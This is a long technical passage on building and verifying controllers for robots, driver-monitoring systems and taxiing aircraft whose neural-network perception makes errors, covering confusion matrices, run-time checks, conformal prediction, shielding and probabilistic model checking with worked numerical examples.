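Designers therefore have to judge how far to trust a pass by counting how often the network is wrong when the check passes. Calinescu and colleagues compare a check that is usually wrong to a weather service that forecasts dry weather on rainy days and rain on dry ones. Regular users learn to take an umbrella when the forecast is dry, so the service is still useful to them, whereas random forecasts would be useless. Designers can likewise use a check without accepting the reasoning behind it, as long as they have measured how its results relate to the network's errors.

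### The robot data with the confidence check

The confidence check splits the robot's test data into two confusion matrices, one for predictions that passed and one for those that failed. The table lists all eight cells and two proportions calculated from them.

| True situation | Check | Prediction | Inputs | Proportion of all inputs in the true class | Proportion of inputs in the true class with the same check result |
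|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision course | pass | collision course | 2,302 | 0.410 | 0.927 |
| Collision course | pass | clear | 180 | 0.032 | 0.073 |
| Collision course | fail | collision course | 2,786 | 0.496 | 0.888 |
| Collision course | fail | clear | 353 | 0.063 | 0.112 |
| Clear | pass | collision course | 1,266 | 0.029 | 0.048 |
| Clear | pass | clear | 25,095 | 0.579 | 0.952 |
| Clear | fail | collision course | 8,447 | 0.195 | 0.496 |
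| Clear | fail | clear | 8,571 | 0.198 | 0.504 |

Of the 28,843 predictions that passed the check, 95 per cent were right, compared with 56 per cent of those that failed. But the check did not catch the 180 cases in which the network confidently predicted "clear" while the robot was on a collision course, a third of all the collision courses the network missed. A controller that lets the robot go only when a "clear" prediction passes the check would avoid the other two thirds, but it would also make the robot wait in 8,571 situations that the network had correctly classified as clear.

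Confidence is also less reliable for collision warnings than for the other predicted class. Only 65 per cent of the collision warnings that passed were correct, although each had a calibrated confidence of at least 0.8. This may be because collision courses made up less than half of the inputs, whereas they made up half of the data that the designers say they collected. With an even split, the same error rates would have made 93 per cent of these warnings correct.

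The first column of proportions contains the joint probabilities that a Markov model needs. The DeepDECS study defines them in its equation 11. For a true class k, a predicted class k′ and a check result v,

p(k, k′, v) = (class-k inputs with prediction k′ and result v) / (all class-k inputs).

Each look at the other agent produces exactly one combination of prediction and check result, so the four probabilities for a true class must add up to 1 (equation 12 in the study). The values for a collision course are 0.410, 0.032, 0.496 and 0.063, which add up to 1.001 because of rounding.

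For a collision course that passed the check, the study's worked example instead divides 2,302 by 2,482, the number of collision-course inputs that passed, and gets 0.93. Results calculated this way are the conditional probabilities in the last column, and they add up to 2 for each true class. A Markov model can't use them as they stand, because the probabilities of leaving a state must add up to 1. (The example also prints 242 instead of 180 in one fraction, although the result next to it fits 180.)

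If an agent is in the way and the prediction has passed the check, the probability that the network has detected the agent is 0.93. If we know only that an agent is in the way, the probability that the robot will receive a correct warning that passes the check is 0.41, because only 44 per cent of predictions pass in that case (0.442 × 0.927 = 0.410). Using the overall pass rate of 59 per cent instead would give 0.546, which is too high because predictions pass more often when the way is clear.

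The mistake may not have affected the synthesised controllers, because the DeepDECS software takes the counts themselves as input. The conditional figures probably come from a diagram in the 2022 version, where Calinescu and colleagues correctly label them as rates within each group.

### How precise the estimates are

Test data are a sample, so every proportion in the table differs somewhat from the true probability. The DeepDECS study relies on the law of large numbers, according to which the proportions approach the true probabilities as the test set grows without limit. For a finite test set, a 1963 inequality by the statistician Wassily Hoeffding gives a margin of error. If designers estimate a probability from n independent inputs, then with confidence 1 − δ the true value lies within

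√( ln(2/δ) / (2n) )

of the estimate. For the 5,621 collision-course inputs and a confidence of 95 per cent (δ = 0.05), the margin is 0.018. The probability of a confident miss, estimated at 0.032, could thus be anywhere between 0.014 and 0.050. Halving the margin takes four times as many inputs, and a margin of 0.001 would take 1.8 million collision-course inputs.

Hoeffding's formula is simple but conservative, because it does not account for the event being rare. An exact binomial calculation gives a narrower interval, roughly 0.028 to 0.037.

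Each additional check doubles the number of possible groups and leaves fewer inputs in each. If the 5,621 inputs were spread evenly over the groups, the margin for an error rate within one group would grow as follows:

| Number of checks | Groups | Inputs per group | Margin at 95 per cent confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 5,621 | 0.018 |
| 1 | 2 | about 2,810 | 0.026 |
| 2 | 4 | about 1,405 | 0.036 |
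| 3 | 8 | about 703 | 0.051 |

Real groups are uneven, so the smallest will have a wider margin than this. For the joint probabilities, n remains 5,621, but splitting the data makes the probabilities smaller, so the same margin is larger relative to them. The number of probabilities to estimate in the robot's model also rises, from four without a check to 32 with three. For all the intervals to hold together with 95 per cent confidence, designers can divide δ by the number of probabilities. The margin for a collision course then rises from 0.021 without a check to 0.025 with three.

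Calinescu and colleagues prove that adding a check never makes the best available controller worse, but the proof assumes that the probabilities are exact. With limited data, an added check may divide the inputs into groups that differ only by chance, and the synthesis would then tailor the controller to those chance differences.

The formula also requires independent inputs, but readings taken from the same driver a few seconds apart are very similar. A thousand readings from ten drivers contain much less information about drivers in general than one reading from each of a thousand drivers, although n is the same.

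### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives a set of classes instead of a single predicted class, and the set contains the true class with a chosen probability, such as 90 per cent. It works with any classifier, whether or not its confidence is calibrated.

The method begins with calibration. Suppose the designers of the driver system have 99 labelled inputs that they did not use for training. They score each input as 1 minus the value that the network gave to the true class, so a high score means that the network gave the right answer a low value. They sort the scores and take the 90th smallest as the threshold q. In general, for n inputs and a permitted error rate α, the threshold is the score in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

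For a new input, the set contains every class that the network assigns a value of at least 1 − q. Suppose q is 0.65, so the threshold is 0.35, and the network assigns 0.50 to attentive, 0.38 to semi-attentive and 0.12 to inattentive. The set then contains attentive and semi-attentive, and a cautious controller can treat the driver as semi-attentive. If the values were instead 0.90, 0.07 and 0.03, the set would contain only attentive.

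The guarantee follows from how the scores rank. If the new input comes from the same source as the 99 others, the score of its true class is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. In 90 of these places it does not exceed q, so the set contains the true class with probability at least 0.9. The guarantee holds even if the network is poor, but the sets are then larger and less useful.

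The 90 per cent is an average, including over possible sets of calibration data. With a particular set of 99 inputs, coverage will typically be a few percentage points above or below 90.

The 90 per cent coverage is also an average over classes, which matters more for safety. In the robot's test data, 89 per cent of inputs are clear. Sets that always contain the true class for clear inputs could contain it for only 13 per cent of collision courses and still reach 90 per cent on average. Designers can prevent this by calibrating each class separately, if they have enough data for each. Coverage is then 90 per cent for collision courses as a group, but it could still be much lower for some of them, such as those involving agents that turn sharply.

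The guarantee does not apply separately to sets that contain a single class, which is when a controller is most likely to act boldly. With two classes, a set that contains both always includes the true one. If half the robot's sets contain both classes, one in five of the remaining sets can be wrong even with overall coverage of 90 per cent. The guarantee also applies to one prediction at a time, so bounding a whole predicted trajectory requires a different calibration step.

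Designers can use conformal sets in a Markov model by counting them as they would the results of a run-time check. For each true class, they record how often the method returns "collision course", "clear" or both, and the controller can then respond differently to each.

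## Building prediction errors into the model and synthesising the controller

DeepDECS starts from a Markov model that assumes perfect perception. Designers write this model by hand. According to Calinescu and colleagues, this takes a few hours for a small or medium-sized system if the engineer knows probabilistic model checking. A program then produces a second model by adding the perception errors that designers have measured on test data, which are given as confusion matrices. Finally, DeepDECS searches for controllers that meet the requirements despite these errors.

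### A model that takes turns

Each state of the perfect-perception model has four parts, written (z, k, t, c). The part z describes the system itself, for example whether the robot is still at its waypoint. The part k is the true class of the environment, which for the robot is "on a collision course" or "clear". The part t is a turn flag. The system can change when t = 1, the environment when t = 2 and the controller's setting when t = 3. The part c is the controller's current setting, here "wait" or "go".

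At a waypoint, the robot looks for another agent and finds one with probability 0.8. If there is none, it travels on. If there is one, the turn passes to the environment, and the robot is on a collision course with probability 0.25. The controller then chooses a setting, and the robot either looks again or travels to the next waypoint.

A real controller has no access to k. DeepDECS therefore adds the predicted class k′ and the results v of the run-time checks, so that a state becomes (z, k, k′, v, t, c). The true class stays in the model because a collision depends on where the other agent really is. The transition probabilities follow three rules:

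| Turn | What changes | Probability in the extended model |
|---|---|---|
| System (t = 1) | z | As in the original model |
| Environment (t = 2) | k, k′ and v | Original probability × p(k, k′, v) |
| Controller (t = 3) | c | A parameter that depends on k′ and v but not on k |

Here p(k, k′, v) is the joint probability of a prediction and check result for a given true class. For example, an agent that is present puts the robot on a collision course with probability 0.25, and the network then confidently predicts "clear" with probability 0.032. The extended model combines these into one transition with probability 0.25 × 0.032 = 0.008.

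*Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023) had already modelled the perception of a vision-based system with confusion matrices from 11,108 test samples, but the system's controller was fixed. DeepDECS treats the controller's probabilities as unknowns and finds values for them.

### The robot by hand

With only the confidence check, the controller can receive four signals. The table gives the probability of each when a look finds another agent.

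| Prediction | Check | Probability of this signal and a collision course | Probability of this signal and a clear way | Chance of a collision course, given the signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision course | pass | 0.102 | 0.022 | 82% |
| Collision course | fail | 0.124 | 0.146 | 46% |
| Clear | fail | 0.016 | 0.148 | 10% |
| Clear | pass | 0.008 | 0.434 | 2% |

Suppose the robot waits whenever the network predicts a collision course. A look ends in a wait if an agent is present and the network gives a warning, which has probability 0.8 × 0.394 = 0.315. It ends in a collision if the network misses an agent on a collision course, with probability 0.8 × 0.024 = 0.019. In the remaining 0.666 of cases, the robot leaves safely. A wait takes the robot back to the start, so the probability of finishing without a collision is

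0.666 / (1 − 0.315) = 0.972,

and the expected number of waits is 0.315 / (1 − 0.315) = 0.46. The same calculation for other controllers gives the following results. The times use the study's values of 9.95 seconds for the trip, 5 seconds for each wait and 2.57 seconds for a collision.

| When the robot waits | Probability of no collision | Expected waits | Expected time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.800 | 0 | 10.5 s |
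| On collision predictions that pass the check | 0.869 | 0.11 | 10.8 s |
| On all collision predictions | 0.972 | 0.46 | 12.3 s |
| On all collision predictions and on "clear" predictions that fail | 0.988 | 0.81 | 14.0 s |
| Whenever another agent is present | 1.000 | 4.00 | 30.0 s |

The first two controllers fail the requirement of 0.9. The robot that waits only on confident warnings ignores any warning that fails the check, and almost half of the collision courses produce such a warning.

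The controller can also choose at random whether to wait. If the robot waits on every warning that passes and on 40 per cent of those that fail, it finishes without a collision with probability 0.904 and takes 11.3 seconds on average. This meets the requirement and is a second faster than waiting on every warning.

Without the check, the controller cannot distinguish between the two kinds of "clear" prediction. To reach 0.988, it would have to wait on a randomly chosen 83 per cent of all "clear" predictions, and the expected number of waits would rise from 0.81 to 2.5.

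The requirement applies to a whole journey, but the model covers only the trip from one waypoint to the next. If a journey has ten such trips and they are independent, the probability of no collision falls from 0.972 to 0.76 for the robot that waits on all warnings, and from 0.988 to 0.89 for the more cautious one, so neither meets the required 0.9. Reaching 0.9 over ten trips requires about 0.99 for each trip.

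The hand calculation counts a collision only if another agent is present, but the program printed in the study records one whenever the robot sets off while k has the value "collision course". Because k starts with this value, a robot that finds nobody at its first look would "collide", and no controller could do better than 0.8. The study reports controllers that meet the limit of 0.9, so the error is probably only in the printed version. Calinescu and colleagues numbered the two classes the other way round in the 2022 version, which may explain the error.

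### Searching for the best controllers

For the robot, Calinescu and colleagues let each waiting probability take the values 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. The model checker PRISM evaluates every combination, and the search discards those that violate the requirement and keeps the Pareto-optimal ones. One check gives four parameters and 11⁴, or 14,641, combinations. A second check gives eight parameters and more than 200 million combinations, although the robot needs only six of the parameters because one pair of check results never occurs.

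Larger problems require a search that does not try every possible controller. In the driver case, EvoChecker used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and varies the best candidates found so far. This produces a good approximation of the Pareto front but may miss some of the best controllers. The model checker still calculates the probabilities and costs of every candidate the search tries, so an incomplete search can lead to a less efficient controller but does not make its calculated figures wrong.

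Calinescu and colleagues have published the program that extends the model, and the networks and data for both cases. *Online Controller Synthesis for Robot Collision Avoidance* (2025) repeats the synthesis after the network is updated.

### Results for the robot

The robot experiment compared four versions of DeepDECS: one without a run-time check, one with the confidence check, one with the robustness check and one with both. Calinescu and colleagues measured how close each Pareto front came to the front for perfect perception. One measure, the inverted generational distance, takes every point on the perfect front, finds the distance to the nearest point on the other front and averages these distances. The other, the hypervolume, is the area between a front and a fixed point that is poor on both objectives. The 2022 version gives these values:

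| Checks | Average distance from the perfect front (lower is better) | Hypervolume (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | 9.83 |
| Confidence | 0.14 | 10.00 |
| Robustness | 0.13 | 10.01 |
| Both | 0.11 | 10.03 |

That version required a collision-free probability of only 0.75, so its values may differ from those in the 2024 study. The order is the same in both. The first check brings most of the improvement and the second adds little, as expected if both checks measure nearly the same thing. Neither measure can be converted directly into seconds or collisions.

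Calinescu and colleagues also synthesised controllers on the assumption that every prediction is correct. The results calculated under this assumption differed considerably from what the controllers achieved. For the robot, the calculated results were too pessimistic, and only two of the controllers on the calculated front met the requirement. Calinescu and colleagues attribute this to the network's lower accuracy when the way is clear. If designers treat every warning as correct, an agent appears to be on a collision course in 39 per cent of cases instead of 25.

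The same assumption can also make designers too optimistic. If they know that the true figure is 25 per cent but believe that the network is always right, they will expect a robot that waits on every warning to never collide and to wait 0.25 times on average. The robot would actually collide in 2.8 per cent of trips and wait 0.46 times on average.

Synthesis took less than an hour on a laptop for each version, and designers have to do it only once. In operation, the main overhead is the run-time checks, which take a fraction of a second.

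For the 2022 version, the researchers also ran the controllers in their robot simulator, on 100 journeys each of 100, 1,000 and 10,000 waypoints. The measured times and collision rates came closer to the model's predictions as the journeys got longer, which is good evidence that the model describes the simulator correctly. But the network's training and test data came from the same simulator, so the experiment could not test how well the controllers would work around agents that move differently.

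### Four theorems

Calinescu and colleagues prove four theorems about the method. The first is that the extended model is a valid Markov chain in which the controller's choices do not depend on the true class. In a valid chain, the probabilities of the transitions out of each state add up to 1. On the system's turn, these are the original probabilities. On the environment's turn, the extension splits each original transition into parts whose shares add up to 1. On the controller's turn, they are the probabilities of its possible choices. Those choices depend on the prediction and the check results, not on the true class, so synthesis cannot produce a controller that relies on information it will lack in operation.

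The second theorem states that whatever a controller can achieve with a network's predictions, some controller with perfect perception can achieve too. The proof turns one controller into the other by averaging. If x(k′, v) is the probability of waiting after prediction k′ and check result v, the robot waits in true situation k with probability

x(k) = Σ p(k, k′, v) × x(k′, v),

where the sum covers all predictions and check results. For example, a robot that waits on every warning waits with probability 0.905 when it is on a collision course and 0.224 when the way is clear. A controller with perfect perception can imitate it by choosing at random with these two probabilities. Designers can therefore test a requirement on the simpler model first. If no controller meets it there, a better network will not help.

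The reverse is not true, according to the third theorem. If two true situations can produce the same signal, some controllers with perfect perception have no equivalent that acts on predictions. In the robot's data, all four signals occur both on a collision course and when the way is clear. A controller that never lets the robot set off on a collision course must therefore wait after every signal. The robot waits four times on average, whereas a robot with perfect perception waits 0.25 times on average and still avoids all collisions.

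The fourth theorem states that adding a run-time check never makes the best available controller worse. This holds because the new controller can ignore the check's result and behave exactly like the old one. Synthesis can also produce a controller that uses the result, but only if that controller is at least as good.

These proofs are about the model, and whether their conclusions hold for a real robot depends partly on how its network's errors behave over time and how much data the designers have.

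### When errors persist

The extended model draws a new prediction and new check results at each observation, with probabilities that depend only on the true class at that moment. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* makes a similar assumption within each environment condition.

A trained network of this kind normally returns the same output for the same input. Its errors look random only because the inputs vary. If the robot waits five seconds and the scene hardly changes, the network will probably repeat its error.

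Suppose a network misses a hazard 10 per cent of the time, and a system acts only if at least one of five predictions reveals the hazard. If the errors are independent, all five predictions miss it with probability 0.1⁵, or 0.00001. If the later predictions always repeat the first result, the probability is 0.1, ten thousand times higher. For cases in between, let each later prediction repeat the previous result with probability r and otherwise be drawn independently. The probability of five misses is then 0.1 × (r + 0.1(1 − r))⁴.

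| Probability of repeating the previous result (r) | Probability of five misses in a row |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00001 |
| 0.5 | 0.009 |
| 0.9 | 0.069 |
| 1 | 0.1 |

If errors persist even moderately from one check to the next, repeating the check loses most of its apparent benefit. This matters in the driver case, where the model checks the driver's state every four seconds. If a driver's glasses interfere with the eye tracker, the network could classify an inattentive driver as attentive for as long as the driver wears them.

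The effect on the robot is different because it leaves as soon as the controller accepts a "clear" prediction. A single miss can therefore cause a collision, whether or not the network would have repeated it. Persistent false alarms are more of a problem. If another agent is nearby but the way stays clear, independent false alarms cause 0.29 waits on average, whereas a persistent one can hold the robot at its waypoint until the scene changes.

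Designers can model errors that persist from one prediction to the next, for instance by including the previous error in the Markov model's state. To estimate how often errors repeat, they need recordings of successive predictions in the same situation. The robot's test data consist of individual situations with randomly placed agents, so designers can estimate only average error rates from them. Using a separate confusion matrix for each condition, such as good or poor light, helps when the condition causes the errors to persist, but not when the cause is something else, such as a particular driver's glasses.

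### Extra checks with limited data

Because the network no longer learns, Calinescu and colleagues classify its errors as aleatory uncertainty, meaning randomness that more knowledge would not reduce. This is reasonable for the errors themselves. But the designers only have estimates of the error rates, which more data would improve, and the fourth theorem assumes the rates are exact.

An extra check can do harm. Suppose the test data contain 100 collision courses and the network misses ten of them, and its true error rate is also 10%. The designers add a useless check that passes half of all predictions at random. On average, five of the ten misses will pass, but about one time in nine, the number that pass will be at most two or at least eight.

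Suppose two misses pass and eight fail. The synthesis then treats a "clear" prediction that passes as much safer than one that fails. If the robot goes only after a "clear" that passes, and the other probabilities are roughly those of the robot's model, it appears to collide in 0.9 per cent of trips but actually collides in 2.3 per cent. With a requirement of 0.99, the synthesis would accept a controller that violates it. The robot would also wait 1.3 times on average instead of 0.46, because it would needlessly wait on half of the "clear" predictions.

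Designers can expose the mistake by using one part of the test data to choose the controller and another part to calculate its collision rate.

The robot's own dataset is large enough to limit this problem for a single check. The probability of a confident miss is between about 0.028 and 0.037. If the other figures are exact, the more cautious controller's probability of no collision is therefore between about 0.987 and 0.990.

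### Controllers that remember earlier predictions

The robot's controller uses only its latest prediction and check result. This loses nothing within the model, because each look is an independent draw, so earlier predictions contain no information about the current situation. But real agents persist from one look to the next, so a confident warning is still a reason for caution even if a confident "clear" follows it.

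A controller can take this into account by maintaining a belief, which is a probability for each possible true state given everything observed so far. For each new prediction, it updates the belief using Bayes' rule. Suppose an agent is present and the robot receives a warning that passes the check, followed by a "clear" that passes. The first signal raises the chance of a collision course from 25 to 82 per cent. The effect of the second depends on how likely the situation is to have changed in the meantime:

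| Between the two looks | Chance of a collision course after both signals |
|---|---|
| The situation is a fresh draw | 2% |
| It stays the same with probability 0.8 and is otherwise a fresh draw | 12% |
| It always stays the same | 21% |

A controller without memory treats all three cases like the first and lets the robot go, but a controller that maintains a belief could make the robot look again.

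Beliefs are even more sensitive to persistent errors than the simple controller, because the belief update usually treats every prediction as independent evidence. After five "clear" predictions in an unchanged situation, with no run-time check, the calculated chance of a collision course falls to about one in 110,000. If the network only repeated its first answer, the correct figure is still about 4 per cent.

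Errors can also be related at a single moment. *Robust Task-Aware State Estimation from Pre-trained Perception* (2026) examines an estimator that combines predictions about several features of a scene and assumes that their errors are independent. When a shared disturbance made the errors occur together in a controlled test, the estimator returned sets of possible states up to 4.6 times larger than necessary, but the sets did not leave out the true state more often. The test did not cover errors that persist over time.

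Shields for partially observable models restrict a system's actions according to its belief about the true state. Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, give three reasons for not using them. First, designers would need to model how each true state produces sensor data, such as camera images, and this may be infeasible. Second, many real systems do not compute beliefs. Third, existing shields of this type only address the requirement that a system almost surely stays safe for ever, which many systems cannot meet.

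The first objection is weaker when the controller receives only the network's predictions. The confusion matrix then gives the probability of each observation, so there is no need to model the images. The two-signal example needed only this matrix and the probability that the situation changes. The best controller is still hard to compute, because a belief can take infinitely many values.

A limited memory is a possible compromise. In the general form of DeepDECS, the controller's choice may also depend on its current setting c. Designers could use c to store the last prediction or the number of recent warnings, and synthesise a controller that responds to it. This would require more parameters and an environment model that represents how situations persist.

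### Shielding with sets of possible states

Scarbro and colleagues propose a shield that uses conformal prediction instead of a belief. They first calculate an ordinary shield, assuming perfect perception. In operation, the network returns a conformal set of possible states, and the shield allows an action only if it is safe enough in every state in the set.

The robot would then go only when the set contains "clear" alone. This rule has the same form as the DeepDECS controller that waits on warnings and on uncertain "clear" predictions. But the shield applies it regardless of how likely a collision is or how much time waiting adds, whereas DeepDECS compares it with other rules and selects it only if it balances collision risk and time well.

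For perfect perception, Scarbro and colleagues prove a bound for the whole run. Let λ be the shield's threshold, the highest least-achievable risk that it accepts for an action. If the system starts in a safe state and always has an allowed action, the probability of harm within n steps is at most

1 − (1 − λ)ⁿ.

In the earlier example with two crossings and an exit, a threshold of 0.2 gives a bound of 0.488 for three steps, while the robot that drives on at both crossings collides with probability 0.271. The bound rises quickly with the number of steps. With a threshold of 0.1, it reaches 0.96 after 30 steps and guarantees almost nothing. To keep the 30-step bound at 0.1, designers would need a threshold of about 0.0035, and the shield might have no action to allow.

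The proof does not cover imperfect perception. In their abstract, Scarbro and colleagues describe the method as providing local safety, meaning that an allowed action very likely leaves a safe way to continue, but in the main text they leave the proof of this to future work. It is difficult to prove because conformal prediction requires calibration data from the same distribution as the inputs in operation, and the shield changes that distribution by changing where the system goes. They suggest collecting new data with the shielded system, recalibrating and repeating, but have not investigated whether this works.

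Coverage at each step would also leave a considerable risk over a long run. If each set contains the true state with probability 0.95 and the errors are independent, at least one of 30 sets misses it with probability 0.79. With a coverage of 0.995, this probability falls to 0.14. After a miss, the shield may allow an unsafe action, although this does not always lead to an accident.

The case study used a simulated wheeled robot to represent an aircraft following the centre line of a taxiway. A network used camera images to classify the robot's distance from the line into five categories and its heading into three, which gives 15 states. The robot failed if it left the taxiway or turned too far. Scarbro and colleagues tested coverages of 95, 99 and 99.5 per cent on runs of up to 30 steps, and compared the results with those of an ordinary shield that treated every prediction as correct.

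The conformal shield generally reduced the probability of failure, and higher coverage reduced it further. But higher coverage also produced larger sets of possible states, and the robot got stuck more often because no action was safe in all of them. For example, if a set includes positions near both edges of the taxiway, steering in either direction is dangerous from one of those positions. At 95 per cent coverage, the robot seldom got stuck and completed more runs than with the ordinary shield. At higher coverage it completed fewer, so part of the reduction in failures came from runs that ended early.

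Scarbro and colleagues count a stuck robot as neither a success nor a failure and do not specify what it should do next. It might take another picture, stop or call an operator. Another picture helps only if the network's errors do not persist, and stopping an aircraft on a taxiway is also risky.

Designers can build the conformal shield without a model of the network's errors and combine it with almost any planner, but they need such a model to find out how often the shielded system fails. Scarbro and colleagues built theirs by counting how often each true state produced each prediction set in the test data. They used 15 per cent of their 5,500 images for testing, or about 55 images per state on average. In this model, too, the network's errors are drawn independently at each step.

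## Verifying a controller together with its learned component

Synthesis generates a new controller, whereas verification checks one that already exists. Engineers need to verify controllers they wrote by hand or trained, and also synthesised ones if somebody later replaces the network or moves the system to new surroundings.

*Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) describes two kinds of check. Model checking covers every possible execution of a model and can return one that violates the requirement. Falsification only searches for a violation, often in a detailed simulator. It is good at finding faults, but it cannot prove that there are none.

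### The actual network or a summary of its errors

A verifier that includes the actual network also needs a model of the camera, because the robot's movements determine which images the network receives next. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) replaces the camera with a generative model that produces one image for each state. This avoids artificial variation between images but leaves out real variation, such as different lighting at the same position. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) includes random variation. Its verifier bounds the images that can occur, then the controller's actions, and then the next states.

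Other methods describe the network's errors instead of analysing its calculations. A contract states a limit on these errors within which the system is safe, and a statistical summary records how often each error occurs.

| What engineers check | What they need | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The actual network with a camera model | A network of modest size and a realistic camera model | Images that the camera model cannot produce |
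| A contract, such as "distance estimates are at most 2 m off" | Evidence that the network stays within the limit | How dangerous the system is when the network exceeds the limit |
| A statistical summary, such as a confusion matrix | Labelled test data for every state | Differences within a state, persistent errors and conditions absent from the data |
| Simulated runs of the whole system | A simulator and time for many runs | Failures that the search does not find or the simulator cannot produce |

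The statistical summary works for networks of any size, because engineers only have to run the network on test data.

### The closed loop as a Markov chain

The sensor, network, controller and dynamics form a closed loop. Suppose an aircraft is slightly to the right of a taxiway's centre line. The network outputs "right" with probability 0.90, in which case the controller steers the aircraft back to the line. It outputs "centre" with probability 0.08, in which case the aircraft stays where it is, and "left" with probability 0.02, in which case the controller steers the aircraft off the taxiway. These three numbers are the transition probabilities from the state "right".

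In general, let α(s, y) be the probability that the network gives estimate y in state s. If g(y) is the controller's command and f(s, g(y)) the state that follows, the probability of moving from s to s′ is

P(s, s′) = Σ α(s, y), summed over all y for which f(s, g(y)) = s′.

The controller's choices are fixed here, so the chain has no unknown parameters, and a model checker can calculate the probability of failure directly.

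### Splitting operation by environment condition

*Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* applies this to TaxiNet, a network in an experimental Boeing system that steers aircraft along taxiways. TaxiNet uses a camera image to estimate the aircraft's heading and its distance from the centre line. It classifies the heading correctly 91 per cent of the time in bright images but only 54 per cent of the time in dark ones. The method therefore uses a separate confusion matrix, and so a separate Markov chain, for each lighting condition.

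A scenario consists of a condition and a number of time steps, here 20. For each starting state, a model checker calculates the probability that the system fails during the scenario and the probability that it ends in each of the other states. The study gives a small example with two working states:

| Start | End in state 1 | End in state 2 | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| State 1 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
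| State 2 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.1 |

If the system starts in state 1 and goes through this scenario twice, it fails with probability

0.2 + 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.34.

The same calculation works when the second scenario has a different table, so engineers can combine scenarios in any order without analysing the whole journey again.

The aircraft fails if it is more than 8 metres from the centre line or more than 35 degrees off course. The results below are for the worst start in which the aircraft has at least about a 0.9 probability of being centred and correctly aligned.

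| First 20 steps | Next 20 steps | Probability of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Bright | Bright | 0.030 |
| Bright | Dark | 0.323 |
| Dark | Bright | 0.368 |
| Dark | Dark | 0.551 |
| Pooled data | Pooled data | 0.307 |

The last row uses one confusion matrix for all images, as if the light changed at random at every step. Its result is ten times too high for a bright taxiway and far too low for a dark one. The order of the conditions also matters, probably because an aircraft that has just crossed a dark stretch often starts the bright one off course. An aircraft that starts at the right-hand edge has a failure probability of 0.215 even over two bright stretches.

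Engineers often can't know the order of conditions in advance. The method can still give a bound if it finds a set of starting conditions that also holds after every scenario that ends without failure. In the small example, suppose the system starts in state 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7. It then fails with probability at most 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.17. If it does not fail, its probability of being in state 1 is again between 0.3 and 0.7. The same argument therefore applies to the next scenario, and the probability of failure in k scenarios is at most 1 − 0.83ᵏ. (The study gives 0.15 instead of 0.17, which is too low for a system that starts in state 1 with probability 0.7.)

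The study derives a limit of 0.306 per stretch for any mixture of bright and dark stretches. The limit rises to 0.52 over two stretches and 0.97 over ten, so it is of little use for a long journey. For bright stretches alone and a suitable start, the limit is 0.01 per stretch, or 0.096 over ten.

Calculating the tables for both lighting conditions took 80 seconds on a laptop, and combining them takes almost no time. By comparison, running PRISM on a single sequence of 64 bright stretches took 482 seconds. In a second case study, a simulated racing car failed with probability 0.069 on four right turns and 0.338 on four left turns, so designers can see where to improve it. However, its controller always received the correct type of track segment, which a real car would also have to recognise.

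According to the study, its failure probabilities should be taken "with a grain of salt" because the models are highly simplified. The models have 15 working states for the aircraft and assume that the network's error rates are the same everywhere within a state. They also treat light as either bright or dark.

### Conservative perception models

Verification with estimated error rates can make a system look safer than it is. Two causes are limited data and error rates that vary within a state, and Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025) address both in *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*. They call a system model conservative if the lowest probability of safety it allows is no higher than the real system's. They build such a model as an interval Markov model, which has a range instead of a single number for each uncertain transition probability. The model checker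 then calculates the lowest and highest probabilities of safety that these ranges allow.

Cleaveland and colleagues use the example of a car that must brake for a stationary obstacle. If the network does not detect the obstacle, the car does not brake. They first divide the distance to the obstacle into bins and calculate a confidence interval for the detection rate in each bin, using an exact binomial method. With 40 bins, for example, each interval must have 99.875 per cent confidence for all of them to hold together with 95 per cent confidence.

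The last step widens the intervals, because the network detects near obstacles more often than distant ones, even within the same bin. In an experiment with simulated perception, the probability of detection at a distance of x metres was

1 / (1 + exp(0.1(x − 35))).

It falls from 0.62 at 30 metres to 0.38 at 40 metres. With unlimited data spread evenly over this bin, the confidence interval would shrink to 0.50, which is wrong at both ends of the bin. Cleaveland and colleagues fit a smooth curve to all the data and widen each bin's interval on both sides by the amount the curve changes within that bin. Here the change is 0.24, so the interval becomes 0.26 to 0.74. Narrower bins need less widening, but each contains less data, so its confidence interval is wider to begin with.

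The proof assumes that the true probability of detection varies within a bin by no more than the fitted curve does. Cleaveland and colleagues say that this largely held in their case studies, and leave theoretical investigation to future work. The assumption could fail if the network detects poorly at one distance, because a smooth curve would not show a narrow dip.

They tested the method with the object detector YOLO11 in the driving simulator CARLA. To build the model, they recorded 181,000 perception results on 500 drives at a constant 6 m/s. They then ran the braking system 500 times from a distance of 50 metres and a speed of 20 m/s, and the car crashed 330 times. A good model should therefore give a probability of safety of around 0.34.

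The ranges from the full method contained the measured result for every bin width. Without the widening step, the ranges contained it only for small bins, and a model that used the plain detection rates never did. However, the full method's ranges can be very wide, and Cleaveland and colleagues describe those from the simulated-perception experiment as quite conservative for large bins.

The perception data average 362 results per drive, and successive images on one drive are very similar. The binomial method assumes independent results, so its intervals may be too narrow. The model also draws each detection independently, so it may underestimate the probability of a long series of misses. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025) instead bounds the errors along whole trajectories, with a separate bound for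 each region of the state space. This method requires the trajectories to be independent of each other, but it allows errors to persist within a trajectory.

### Improving the model with simulated failures

*Counterexample-Guided Synthesis of Perception Models and Control* (Ghosh, Pant and colleagues, 2021) describes a method that uses failures to improve both the perception model and the controller. The method starts with a simple model of perception and synthesises a controller that is safe under that model. It then searches for failures of this controller in a full simulator that includes the actual perception software. If it finds any, it adds the observed perception errors to the simple model and synthesises a new controller. The loop ends successfully when the search finds no failure within a fixed number of attempts.

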